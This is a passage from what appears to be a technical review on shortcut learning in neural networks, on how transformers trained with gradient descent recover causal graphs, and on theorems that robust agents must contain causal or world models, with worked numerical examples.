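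Linear regression uses squared error, which also penalises scores that are too high. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove that with plenty of data it learns essentially no reliance on the shortcut unless its weights are penalised. At the penalty that gives the lowest error on data like the training data, reliance on the shortcut is still increasing with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty for ordinary test accuracy would therefore choose a model that uses the shortcut.

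### A proof for a nonlinear network

Much of this theory concerns linear models or linear approximations of networks. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes a two-layer nonlinear network over a whole training run. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone helps predict the label. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction q of the examples. The remaining numbers are random.

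Their analysis divides training into phases:

- In a very short opening phase, the weights on the shortcut take on the signs they need to predict the label.
- The shortcut component then grows exponentially. The XOR component grows at a similar rate per step, but its head start is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network's answer is simply the third number for almost every input.
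- During the remaining phase, which takes up most of the training run, the shortcut grows more slowly because the network already classifies ordinary examples confidently. The same confidence now suppresses the growth of the XOR component exponentially.

By the theorem, accuracy tends to 1 on ordinary examples and to 0 on reversed ones as d grows. The network fails on the reversed examples even with about as many training examples as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. This result combines two of the proposed causes. The network learns the simpler feature faster, and once that feature fits the training data, little gradient is left for learning the other.

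The theorem holds only if the share of reversed examples, q, shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows. Reversed examples can still be numerous, because each training step uses far more than d examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar need the condition on q only for the last phase, to ensure that the shortcut never starts to shrink. The theorem does not cover data sets with a fixed share of reversed examples, such as the 5% in Waterbirds. It also covers only a training run of a certain length, so it does not rule out the network learning XOR later.

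Simulations with 100 inputs suggest that this happens when q is a large enough constant. The shortcut component grew, overshot and shrank, and after about 500 steps several neurons had learned XOR, while the others kept the shortcut. For an idealised single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate that the XOR component grows at a rate of 2q(1 − q) × log((1 − q)/q). This rate is 0.40 when 10% of the examples are reversed and 0.09 when 1% are, so the XOR component emerges about four times more slowly at 1%.

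### Shortcuts as short descriptions

The amount of data matters as well as the length of training. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description has to include the predictive rule itself, plus corrections wherever the rule predicts badly. For a data set of N examples, the ideal learner picks the rule p that minimises

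L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. The first term is a fixed price and the second grows with the data, so a larger data set justifies a more complex rule.

Suppose there are three candidates. The first uses a simple shortcut. The second is robust and uses only the core feature. The third also uses complex cues to where each example came from, such as the markings of a particular hospital's X-ray machine. These cues improve its predictions until the hospital replaces the machine. The numbers below are invented.

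| Rule | Bits for the rule | Extra bits per label | Total, N = 1,000 | Total, N = 10,000 | Total, N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shortcut | 100 | 0.50 | 600 | 5,100 | 50,100 |
| Robust rule | 1,000 | 0.20 | 1,200 | 3,000 | 21,000 |
| Robust rule plus complex cues | 10,000 | 0.05 | 10,050 | 10,500 | 15,000 |

The robust rule takes 900 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.30 bits per label, so it overtakes the shortcut at N = 900 / 0.30 = 3,000. The third rule takes 9,000 more bits than the robust one and saves a further 0.15 bits per label, so it overtakes the robust rule at N = 9,000 / 0.15 = 60,000. Between these sizes, the robust rule gives the shortest total description. More data helps below this window and does harm above it, which none of the other accounts predicts. If the complex cues took few enough bits to describe, there would be no window.

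Marty and colleagues tested the theory on a version of Coloured MNIST in which networks had to classify digits as small or large. The digit's shape was the core feature, its colour was a simple shortcut, and a strip of pixels at the edge showed one of many patterns that also helped predict the label. They trained networks on data sets of different sizes and recorded the size at which shuffling one feature began to hurt accuracy more than shuffling another. Across all the settings they tried, these sizes had a correlation of 0.976 with the theory's predictions.

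The theory predicts a sudden switch because its candidate rules cannot share features, but the networks changed over gradually. The agreement is also less independent than it looks, because Marty and colleagues estimated how many bits a rule needs by training networks on one feature at a time and adding up their excess error until they had learned it. A "simple" rule is therefore one that such networks learn from few examples. The theory successfully predicts how networks trade off features from how they learn each one separately, but it does not explain why they learn colour more easily than shape.

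### Features that networks learn but underuse

If a shortcut only slows the learning of the core feature, networks should often end up learning both. As noted earlier, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* found that core features remain readable inside failing networks. It also describes a repair method based on this finding. After training a network as usual, the method replaces only the last layer, which weights the learned features, with a new one fitted on a small data set in which the shortcut does not predict the label.

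The table gives accuracy in per cent on the worst group, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Data set | Task | Shortcut | Standard training | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Kind of bird | Background | 74.9 (98.1) | 92.9 (94.2) |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 46.9 (95.3) | 88.3 (91.3) |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence contradicts another | Words such as "no" | 65.9 (82.8) | 74.7 (82.1) |
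| CivilComments | Whether a comment is toxic | Mentions of social groups | 55.6 (92.1) | 70.1 (87.2) |

On Waterbirds and CivilComments, these results are slightly better than those of a leading method that requires a group label for every training example. Average accuracy falls because the shortcut helped on most examples.

The networks in the table had already trained on large general collections of images or text, and may have learned many of the core features there. But the composite-image networks in *Last Layer Re-Training* had no such pretraining, and the core feature was hard to recover only when the images were like those of Shah and colleagues and the digit matched the photograph in every training image. When 1% of the images broke the match, the networks learned the photographs well. The extreme form of simplicity bias thus seems to require a perfect shortcut and a large difference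 in complexity between the shortcut and the core feature.

Retraining the last layer is also less effective when earlier layers carry the bias. Image networks tend to classify by texture, whereas people go by shape. On images where the two conflict, retraining the last layer raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on images with altered textures raised it to 81.4%. Last-layer retraining also requires someone who knows what the shortcut is and can supply data without it.

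Qiu and colleagues show why intervening on the last layer is so effective. In their networks, one set of neurons came to respond to the shortcut and another to the core feature, and a new last layer reduces the weight on the shortcut neurons. When the shortcut was highly reliable, these neurons persisted long after the network had learned the core feature, even with regularisation. When the shortcut agreed with the label only about 60% of the time, the network gradually lost it.

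They also found that when the two features are similar in complexity, a network can learn both at once instead of learning the shortcut first. This is a problem for methods such as *Just Train Twice*, which stop a first training run early, assume that the examples the network gets wrong are the reversed ones, and give those more weight in a second run. The assumption worked on data with a very simple shortcut, but when the features were closer in complexity, the selected examples overlapped poorly with the true reversed ones.

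### When imbalance helps

A common remedy for shortcuts is to balance the training data until the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, describe a case where this is the worst choice. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number is odd or even. A run counted as successful if the network at some point correctly classified all 2,048 test examples, in which the shortcut always gave the wrong answer.

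| Share of training examples in which the shortcut is right | Successful runs, one layer | Successful runs, two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 70% | 2 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 90% | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The two-layer networks in the table have two attention heads, the components that select which inputs to combine, and the one-layer networks have one.

Chou and Hoang attribute the result to "shortcut saturation". Once the network has learned the shortcut, ordinary examples have almost no error left and contribute little to the gradient, so the reversed examples dominate training. When the shortcut holds for 90% of examples, the two-weight model predicts that a reversed example contributes nine times as much gradient as an ordinary one when only the shortcut has been learned and its weight is optimal. Chou and Hoang measured a ratio of 8.8 in the one-layer networks, which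 continued to rely on the shortcut, and 16.8 in the two-layer networks. Gradient starvation also depends on the shrinking gradient from ordinary examples. The two cases differ in whether the network has the capacity to learn a second rule from the remaining signal.

The evidence for this mechanism is correlational, and the role of depth is uncertain. In a variant of the task that used remainders after division by three, one-layer networks did better than two-layer ones. With stronger regularisation, 21 of 30 two-layer networks reached a perfect score at 90%, but 15 of them later fell back to near-shortcut performance.

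The networks that failed at 50% did not learn to add, but they did not learn a shortcut either, because the largest number carries no information about the label there. With smaller numbers, which make the task easier, two-layer networks succeeded on balanced data in every run. Imbalance may therefore help mainly when the core rule is too hard to learn without a partial success to build on. Learning whether the largest number is odd could plausibly be such a partial success, because it is one of the five facts that determine whether the sum is odd.

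## When gradient descent recovers a causal graph

Gradient descent can learn the structure behind the data, rather than a shortcut, on tasks where accurate prediction depends on that structure. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) designed such a task and proved that a small transformer trained on it stores a causal graph in its weights.

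### A task with a hidden graph

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, such as words or letters, in layers. For each position in the sequence, an attention layer scores that position and every earlier one. It converts these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, then outputs the weighted average of those positions' contents. A position "attends to" the positions with large weights.

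In the task, a hidden graph links the positions of the sequence. Each position has at most one parent, which comes earlier in the sequence. If position 3 is the parent of position 5, the probabilities for the token at 5 depend on the token at 3. The graph stays the same throughout training, but every sequence has new transition probabilities, meaning the probability of each token given each parent token. The last token is uniformly random, and the network has to predict the next token, whose parent is that last token.

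Since the transition probabilities are new each time, the network has to estimate them from the sequence. If the last token is A, the best evidence about the next one comes from the tokens at positions whose parent holds an A. The network can count those tokens to get the estimate, but it can find them only if it has learned which position is the parent of which.

Two attention layers are enough. In the first, every position attends to its parent and copies the parent's token next to its own. In the second, the last position attends to all positions whose copied token matches the last token, and averages those positions' own tokens.

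If each position's parent is the position before it, this circuit is an induction head. Given a prompt of the form "A B … A", an induction head predicts B. The version in this task averages over whatever followed each earlier A. Earlier research had found induction heads in language models and linked them to in-context learning, the ability to learn from a prompt without changing the weights.

### Why the gradient points to the parents

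The proof concerns a simplified transformer in which training changes only two blocks of weights. The first block sets how much each position attends to the others in the first layer, and the second sets how strongly the second layer matches equal tokens. Training adjusts the first block, then the second, using the exact average loss over all possible sequences.

At the start, the first layer spreads its attention evenly and the network predicts each token according to its overall frequency in the sequence. Nichani and colleagues calculate the gradient from this point. Apart from an error that shrinks as sequences get longer, it depends on a score for each pair of positions:

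g(i, j) = average of [π(token at i | token at j) / μ(token at i)] − 1.

Here π is the transition probability and μ is a token's overall frequency. The ratio measures how much more likely the token at i would be if j were its parent. The average is over both sequences and sets of transition probabilities.

When j is the parent of i, the score equals the chi-squared mutual information between the two tokens, which measures how far they are from being independent. It is the sum of (P(x, y) − P(x)P(y))² / (P(x)P(y)) over all pairs of values, and it is zero only if the tokens are independent. When j is any other earlier position, the score is at most the average of two mutual informations, the one between i and its parent and the one between i and j.

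The data processing inequality implies that if W affects Z only through Y, then W cannot carry more information about Z than Y does. Every earlier position is connected to i only through i's parent, so none can carry more information about i than the parent does. The inequality is strict under the theorem's assumptions, so the parent gets the highest score.

### A chain of three tokens

The first three positions of a long chain, 1 → 2 → 3, illustrate the calculation. Each position holds either A or B, and the two tokens are equally frequent overall. Each token after the first matches its parent with probability 0.9 in a third of the sequences and 0.3 in the rest.

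In the first kind of sequence, the ratio π/μ is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 when two tokens match and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 when they differ. Positions 2 and 3 match 90% of the time, so the score is 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 − 1 = 0.64. Positions 1 and 3 match if the token changed twice or not at all. The probability of this is 0.82, so the score is 0.512.

| Where position 3 could attend | Repeat probability 0.9 | Repeat probability 0.3 | Average over all sequences |
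|---|---|---|---|
| Position 2 (parent) | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Position 1 (grandparent) | 0.512 | −0.064 | 0.128 |
| Position 3 (itself) | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0 |

Each gradient step changes the attention to a position in proportion to its current weight times the difference between its score and the weighted average score. When the weights are equal, the average is 0.149, and only the parent scores higher. With a step size of 10, attention to the parent rises from 33% to 53% after one step and 74% after two, and it keeps rising until the parent has nearly all of the attention.

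The table also shows why the transition probabilities have to vary across sequences. If every sequence had a repeat probability of 0.9, position 3 would score highest with itself, at 0.8, and the first layer would not learn the graph. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the transition probabilities average to uniform, which makes a position's score for attending to itself zero.

Positions without a parent score zero everywhere, so their attention stays spread out. Once the first layer encodes the graph, the second stage of training makes the network match equal tokens more strongly. The loss then approaches its lowest possible value as sequences get longer. Nichani and colleagues also prove that the trained network predicts accurately under transition probabilities unlike any in training, as long as none is too close to zero.

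Before the network learns the graph, it relies on a simple cue, token frequency. A concurrent study cited by Nichani and colleagues observed transformers using token frequencies first and pairs of neighbouring tokens later. Frequencies leave a large error in this task, so the gradient does not shrink to almost nothing, as it would with a shortcut that fits nearly every example.

### Experiments and several parents

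In the experiments, Nichani and colleagues trained all the weights of a two-layer transformer, and the same structure appeared without being imposed. They generated 20 random graphs over 20 positions and measured how much of each position's attention went to its true parent. The average was 0.837, with a standard deviation of 0.054 across graphs, compared with about 0.14 for evenly spread attention. A more standard transformer, with ordinary processing layers between the attention layers, also learned attention patterns close to the graph.

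If a position has several parents, one attention pattern can't single out each of them. Nichani and colleagues constructed a solution with one attention head per parent, each with its own weights. They then trained transformers on three graphs, two with two parents per position and one with three. In every case each head learned a different set of parents. The heads needed small random starting weights, because identical heads would receive identical gradients and stay identical.

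They did not prove that training finds this solution. In *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove a convergence result for nodes with several parents, but they had to change the training objective. If every head maximises ordinary mutual information, all heads settle on the same parent, the most informative one. The new objective gives each head its own target, based on how the child's token depends on one particular parent. With one version of this objective, attention provably converges to the true graph.

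The network in this proof receives estimates of the modified mutual information for every pair of positions instead of learning by predicting tokens, and the designer has to specify the number of parents. The result therefore shows that gradient-based training can store such a graph in attention weights, but it doesn't show that training on ordinary token prediction would do so.

### Comparison with the Chow-Liu algorithm

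Chow and Liu published a method in 1968 that also builds a tree from mutual information. It computes the mutual information between every pair of variables and chooses the tree whose links have the largest total mutual information. Among all trees, this one makes the observed data most probable.

In the three-token example, the chi-squared mutual information averages 0.32 between positions 1 and 2 and between positions 2 and 3, but about 0.15 between positions 1 and 3. The best tree keeps the two strong links and drops the weak one. If the order of the variables is known, the method simplifies to linking each variable to the earlier one that shares the most information with it. Nichani and colleagues show that gradient descent on the first layer behaves like this simplified version.

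The Chow-Liu algorithm is designed to calculate mutual information, while in the transformer mutual information arises from the gradient of a prediction loss. Both recover the same kind of object. If the order of the variables is unknown, the Chow-Liu tree has undirected edges, so the chain, the reversed chain and the fork from the introduction all produce the same tree.

### In what sense the graph is causal

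The arrows in the transformer's graph get their direction from the order of the tokens. Causes always come before their effects in the task, and attention cannot reach later positions. Without that restriction on attention, position 2 in the example would score 0.32 with both its parent, position 1, and its child, position 3, so gradient descent would not favor the cause.

The network learns a single graph over a very long training run, and that graph is then fixed in its weights. It adapts to new transition probabilities, but it doesn't infer a new graph from new data. If position 5 began to depend on position 4 instead of position 3, the first layer would still attend from position 5 to position 3.

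The theorem also assumes that nothing relevant is hidden. Suppose an unrecorded token H is the parent of both position 1 and position 3, with the same transition probabilities as in the example. Position 3 would then score 0.128 with position 1 and zero with itself, so it would come to attend to position 1, which has no effect on it. The data processing argument identifies the most informative available position, which cannot be the cause if the cause is hidden.

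Finally, the network never has to predict the effect of an intervention on an earlier token. The last token is random and has no causes within the sequence, so the next token has the same distribution whether the last token is observed or set. Good performance on the task therefore does not show that the network distinguishes observation from intervention. Of the three claims in the introduction, the result supports the one about weights, because researchers can read the causal graph for this task directly from the first layer.

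### Causal discovery as a by-product of forecasting

Researchers have a similar hope for networks that forecast time series, such as temperatures or share prices. If a forecaster has to learn which past values matter for which future ones, they might be able to extract a causal graph from any trained forecaster. This idea is closely related to Granger causality, an older statistical concept. X Granger-causes Y if past values of X improve forecasts of Y that already use Y's own past.

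Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) prove in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* that, under four conditions, a past value is a direct cause of a variable exactly when the forecaster's predicted distribution for that variable is sensitive to it, with all other past values held fixed. They assume that hidden variables create no misleading dependences, no effect is instantaneous, the forecaster sees far enough back to include every cause, and no effects happen to cancel out (faithfulness).

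Researchers trained transformers on simulated time series, measured how sensitive each forecast was to each past value, and treated the largest sensitivities as causal links. This method recovered causal graphs about as well as, or better than, several dedicated discovery algorithms, especially with nonlinear effects, long delays and plenty of data. In simple linear systems, the dedicated algorithms needed less data. Accuracy fell as the number of hidden variables grew. Raw attention weights were useful for finding causal links in one-layer transformers but of little use in deep ones, where later layers mix the contents of many positions. Reading the graph directly from attention, as in the three-token example, may therefore not work in large networks.

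Wang and colleagues note that the theorem holds for any model that fits the conditional distribution, not only for the transformers in the paper's title. The causal conclusion comes from the four conditions, and the transformer is a flexible way to estimate the forecasts.

Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, began with a similar claim, but most of it failed their later tests. They trained Mamba, a sequence model that is an alternative to the transformer, to predict the next step of a series. They then multiplied its input weights by its output weights to get a strength for every possible link. In early experiments, these strengths matched the true graph well, and adding interventional data seemed to improve them more than it improved the results of a standard regression method.

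They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true link above a randomly chosen false one, so that 0.5 is chance. Five sets of controls followed:

- **Architecture.** A purely linear model with the same bottleneck matched or beat Mamba on all six synthetic data sets. On one of them it scored 0.94 and Mamba 0.52.
- **Tuned regression.** The bottleneck model recovered the graph better than the best tuned linear regression in only 6 of 48 settings, and its forecasts were worse in all 48.
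- **Clear ground truth.** On Lorenz-96, a standard set of equations loosely based on the atmosphere, Granger tests scored 0.979 and PCMCI, a dedicated discovery algorithm, 0.986. The Mamba readout scored 0.722.
- **Interventions.** About 60% of the apparent benefit of interventional data came from having more data. When the interventions held a variable at a constant value, the advantage over regression almost disappeared, with an average of 0.002. It persisted only when they replaced the variable with fresh random numbers at every step.
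- **Other methods.** Granger tests gained from the random interventions too, and with 30 variables they gained more than the bottleneck did.

The fourth control is less damaging than it sounds, because replacing a variable's equation with random numbers is also an intervention in Pearl's sense, and it resembles a randomised trial more than holding the variable constant does. But the last control suggests that the gain had little to do with Mamba. Lade and colleagues attribute the gain to robustness. The regression method fits a separate equation for each variable, and these equations got worse when the data included random values that past values could not predict.

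The rankings in such comparisons can depend on a few links. In one climate data set, two of the six supposed causal links joined two measures of the same physical signal. Removing those two links moved Granger tests from first place to last and the Mamba readout from fourth to first.

With 20 variables, 300 time steps and mild nonlinearity, the bottleneck still beat the best tuned regression by an average of 0.121, but it had no such advantage when the nonlinearity was stronger or absent. It also improved somewhat more than regression when given more observations.

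These findings show that success on synthetic series is weak evidence of a special causal ability, because linear regression often succeeds on the same series. When causes precede their effects and no variables are hidden, learning to forecast accurately reveals most of the causal graph. The findings do not directly refute Wang and colleagues, who measured the sensitivity of a whole network instead of multiplying two weight matrices.

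### Do networks learn faster in the causal direction?

Another line of research tries to infer causal direction from the speed of training. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* introduced the idea in 2019. It compared two models of variables A and B, where A causes B. One model had the correct arrow and the other had it reversed. After an intervention changed the distribution of A, both models trained on the new data. The correct model adapted faster because it only had to update its distribution of A, whereas the reversed model had to update both its distribution of B and its distribution of A given B. The difference was largest within the first 10 to 20 examples.

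In *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, Le Priol and Bengio (2020) confirmed that the correct causal model adapts much faster than the reversed one after interventions on the cause, but they found cases where the reversed model adapts faster after interventions on the effect.

*Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (Tamim, 2026) makes the bolder claim that training speed can reveal causal direction without interventions. One network learns to predict Y from X and another to predict X from Y. The network whose error first falls below a fixed threshold is supposed to be the one that predicts the effect from the cause. The theorem assumes that Y = f(X) + noise, where the noise is independent of X and f is nonlinear and one-to-one. It also assumes that both variables have the same scale and that the loss is well behaved near its minimum.

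Assumptions of this kind can make the causal direction identifiable, so the claim does not conflict with the limits on observational data. But the proof has gaps. It relies on the claim that an imperfect reverse network's errors remain correlated with its input, while the forward network's errors become independent of its input as it approaches the best solution. An imperfect forward network can also have correlated errors, and a perfect reverse network has none.

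The proof also includes the claim that the lowest achievable error is always smaller in the causal direction. Blöbaum, Janzing and colleagues (2018) had proved a similar inequality in *Analysis of cause-effect inference by comparing regression errors*, but only for nearly noiseless relationships without confounders, and only by assuming that the slope of f is unrelated to the distributions of the cause and the noise. Without that last assumption, the inequality can fail. Suppose X almost always lies within 0.1 of −1 or 1, and f has a slope of 3 there and 0.5 in between. When the noise is small, the lowest achievable error of the reverse network is about one fifteenth of the forward network's.

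In Tamim's simulations, the method found the right causal direction in all 30 runs with a sine function and all 30 with an exponential. The success with sine is puzzling because sine is not one-to-one over the full range of values that the theorem assumes for X. With a cubic function, the method was right in 26 of 30 runs when both variables had the same scale and in 6 of 30 when they did not. In one of the successful cubic runs, the forward network reached the error threshold after 161 steps, while the reverse network levelled off just above it. Such a gap may reflect how low an error each network can reach more than how fast it learns.

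The method necessarily fails on linear relationships with normal noise. On data from model A in the introduction, for example, the two networks would train in the same way. It also fails when f is not one-to-one. With Y = X² plus noise, the best guess for X is zero whatever Y is, because positive and negative values are equally likely. In one test, the reverse network learned this within 25 steps, while the forward network took 1,000 steps to learn its own function, and the method chose the wrong direction in all ten runs.

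Tamim also tested the method on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, 108 pairs of real-world variables with known directions, and reports 96% accuracy. Always choosing the more common direction would give 72.2%. Yet the great majority of the pairs had scores near zero, meaning that the two networks took almost equally long. To reach the threshold of 0.05, one variable must explain about 95% of the variance of the other, and many real-world pairs are too noisy for that. If neither network reaches the threshold within 10,000 steps, the result is a tie, so the accuracy depends on how ties are counted. The test covered only pairs of single variables, so it doesn't show whether training speed could help orient the arrows of a larger graph.

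## Why success under many changes requires a causal model

A network can forecast well without a causal graph if conditions stay the same. Richens and Everitt consider agents that keep making good decisions when conditions change in many ways. Such an agent's choices reveal the causal model of its environment, whatever the agent's architecture or training.

### The decision task and the three theorems

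In their setting, an agent observes some variables, or none, and makes one decision. A utility function scores the outcome, which depends on the decision and on some of the variables. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing a decision given what it observes. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy, so an optimal agent has zero regret.

Circumstances change through local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. Such a rule can fix the variable at one value, add a constant to it, or swap "yes" and "no". A mixture of local interventions picks one of several at random, with known probabilities. Richens and Everitt use local interventions because these make sense for any causal graph. A non-local intervention that made X depend on Y would create a cycle if X already caused Y.

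The theorems also assume that the decision does not affect any variable that influences the utility, which holds for labelling an image but not for steering a car. They further assume that no single policy is best in every version of the environment, since an agent could follow such a policy without knowing anything about the environment.

Under these assumptions, the first theorem shows that if an agent chooses optimally under every mixture of local interventions, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that directly or indirectly affect the utility. This holds for almost every decision task. The exceptions are finely tuned tasks, such as one in which a variable changes how widely another varies but never changes the expected utility of any decision.

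The second theorem covers agents with some regret. The probabilities recovered from their choices are approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. The recovered graph may lack arrows for weak effects, but it contains no false ones.

The third theorem proves the converse, that anyone who has the causal model, including all common causes, can work out the best policy for any intervention and any utility function of the model's variables. If the model is slightly wrong, regret grows in proportion to its error. For this class of tasks, an approximate causal model is therefore necessary and sufficient for low regret under all local interventions.

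### Reading a graph from an agent's choices

The proof relies on the points where the agent's best choice switches. The following example uses probabilities from Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025) in an invented story.

A babysitting robot decides each night whether to warm a bottle. It scores 1 if it warms the bottle when the baby is awake or leaves it cold when the baby is asleep, and 0 otherwise. The dog barks on half of all nights. The baby is awake on 90% of the nights with barking and 30% of the nights without. An observer wants to know whether the dog wakes the baby or the baby makes the dog bark, but can see only the robot's decisions.

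Suppose the dog wakes the baby. If someone keeps the dog quiet, the baby sleeps with probability 0.7, so the robot should leave the bottle cold. If someone wakes the baby, the robot should warm the bottle. Suppose someone keeps the dog quiet with probability q and otherwise wakes the baby, and the robot knows q but not which of the two happened. The baby is asleep with probability 0.7q, so leaving the bottle cold is better only if 0.7q > 0.5, which means q > 5/7. The observer varies q, finds that the robot's choice switches at 5/7, and calculates that the baby sleeps with probability 0.5 / (5/7) = 0.7 when the dog is kept quiet.

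The observer then repeats the procedure, this time with someone making the dog bark. The robot would normally warm the bottle in this case, so the second part of the mixture must be to put the baby to sleep.

| | Dog wakes baby | Baby sets off dog |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the baby is awake, dog kept quiet | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Switching point, dog kept quiet | 5/7 | 5/6 |
| Chance that the baby is awake, dog made to bark | 0.9 | 0.6 |
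| Switching point, dog made to bark | 5/9 | 5/6 |

If the baby sets off the dog, the baby is awake on 60% of nights no matter how we control the dog. The two causal models produce the same observational records but different switching points.

In Richens and Everitt's own example, the utility depends on both hidden variables, so the observer can also test for an effect in the opposite direction, using four switching points in total. In larger graphs, the procedure starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works backwards. To find a variable's direct causes, the observer fixes the values of all the other variables, then changes those values one at a time. The observer can use the probabilities already recovered for the later steps of a causal chain to solve for the probabilities of the earlier steps.

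The observer must know the utility function and the list of variables, and be able to consult the robot under every mixture. Even so, it is surprising that a single yes-or-no decision can reveal how hidden variables affect one another.

A robot with some regret may switch too early or too late. If it can lose up to 0.1 points on average, it could switch anywhere between q = 0.64 and q = 0.79 when the dog is quiet. The observer would then estimate the chance that the baby is asleep as somewhere between 0.64 and 0.78, instead of 0.7. This is accurate enough to establish that barking matters, because the true chance when the dog barks is only 0.1. If barking only lowered the chance from 0.70 to 0.65, the observer could not be sure that there was an arrow.

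Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. The simulated agent chose at random whenever the worse decision was within its permitted regret. When that limit was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift, the procedure found the right graph in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The simulation calculated the agent's choices from the true model, so it tested whether an observer can extract a causal model, not whether training can produce one.

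### A causal question inside every guarantee

The theorems also imply that no learning algorithm can guarantee low regret under every local intervention on features and labels unless its training data contain enough information to identify the causal graph. This is because the algorithm's policies are a function of those data.

For example, records from models A and B in the introduction cannot support such a guarantee. Additional data could help, even without labels. If intervening on the label changes the distribution of the features, the label affects the features.

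### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that face new goals in an environment whose rules stay the same. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities, and the paper calls a list of these probabilities a world model. Unlike in the original theorems, the agent's actions change the state of the environment.

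A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far its chance of success falls short of the best possible one. With δ = 0.1, for example, it achieves every goal with at least 90% of the best possible probability. From the agent's policy, an observer can estimate any transition probability P with an error of at most

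√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P = 0.35 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for n = 100 and 0.007 for n = 10,000. Even with δ = 0.9, it is at most 0.02 for n = 10,000. An unreliable agent can therefore still need an accurate model, as long as it does better than chance on very long tasks. Rare events are an exception, since for P = 0.001, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the error can be about five times P.

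The procedure estimates a probability from the agent's choices between two bets. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.35. The observer gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways: if its first action is a, the door must open at most k times in the next 20 pulls, and if its first action is b, the door must open more than k times. The agent's first action shows which outcome it treats as more likely. An optimal agent picks b for every k up to 6 and a from 7 onwards, because the chance of at most six openings is 42% and the chance of at most seven is 60%. The value of k at which the agent switches is close to the expected number of openings, 20 × 0.35 = 7, so dividing that value by 20 gives an estimate of the probability.

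Richens and colleagues also prove that agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no world model. Even when such an agent is optimal, its choices give no useful bounds on any individual transition probability.

In an experiment, agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions all failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered probabilities still became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals, with an average error roughly proportional to 1/√n.

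A world model in this sense contains less causal information than a full causal graph. A robot might know how often ringing the doorbell leads to a barking dog, an awake baby, or both. That is enough to plan when to ring the bell, but not to tell whether the dog wakes the baby or the baby makes the dog bark. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

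### Random choices and hidden states

Their proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the environment and never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026) drops both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

If an agent randomises its choices, its failure rate has to be below one half. An agent that tosses a fair coin between the two bets succeeds half of the time, which is always at least half as often as the best agent, but an observer learns nothing from its choices. Below that limit, the observer looks for the value of k at which the agent's more frequent choice changes. In the lever example, with 20 pulls and a failure rate of up to 0.2, the estimate could be 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35. The error still shrinks as 1/√n, but the bound is looser than for agents that do not randomise.

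Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that do not randomise. The observer can ask the agent to choose between r openings in a row and s failures in a row. If the door opens with probability 0.35, an optimal agent prefers two openings to five failures, since 0.35² = 0.123 is greater than 0.65⁵ = 0.116. But it prefers four failures to two openings. From these two choices, the observer can infer that the probability is between about 0.346 and 0.382. With these goals the error shrinks faster, as log n / n.

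The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually pull the lever often enough, and it may achieve a goal without ever knowing that it has. It needs knowledge only for its first action, the bet. Cifuentes notes that the result may fail if the agent is penalised for taking too long, and that it does fail if goals refer only to what the agent can observe. The result is therefore weak evidence that practical agents must model what they cannot see.

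*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) again uses bets but takes a different approach to hidden states. The argument requires only good average performance across a set of tasks, not a guarantee for each one. Agents that cannot observe everything can perform well only if their memory tracks what is likely to be true.

### What the theorems leave open

These theorems show what a robust agent must contain if one exists, but not that gradient descent produces one. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that an incentive to learn a causal model does not mean that simple reward training is enough to learn it. If a network relies on the background in Waterbirds, the theorems imply only that it will fail under some shifts.

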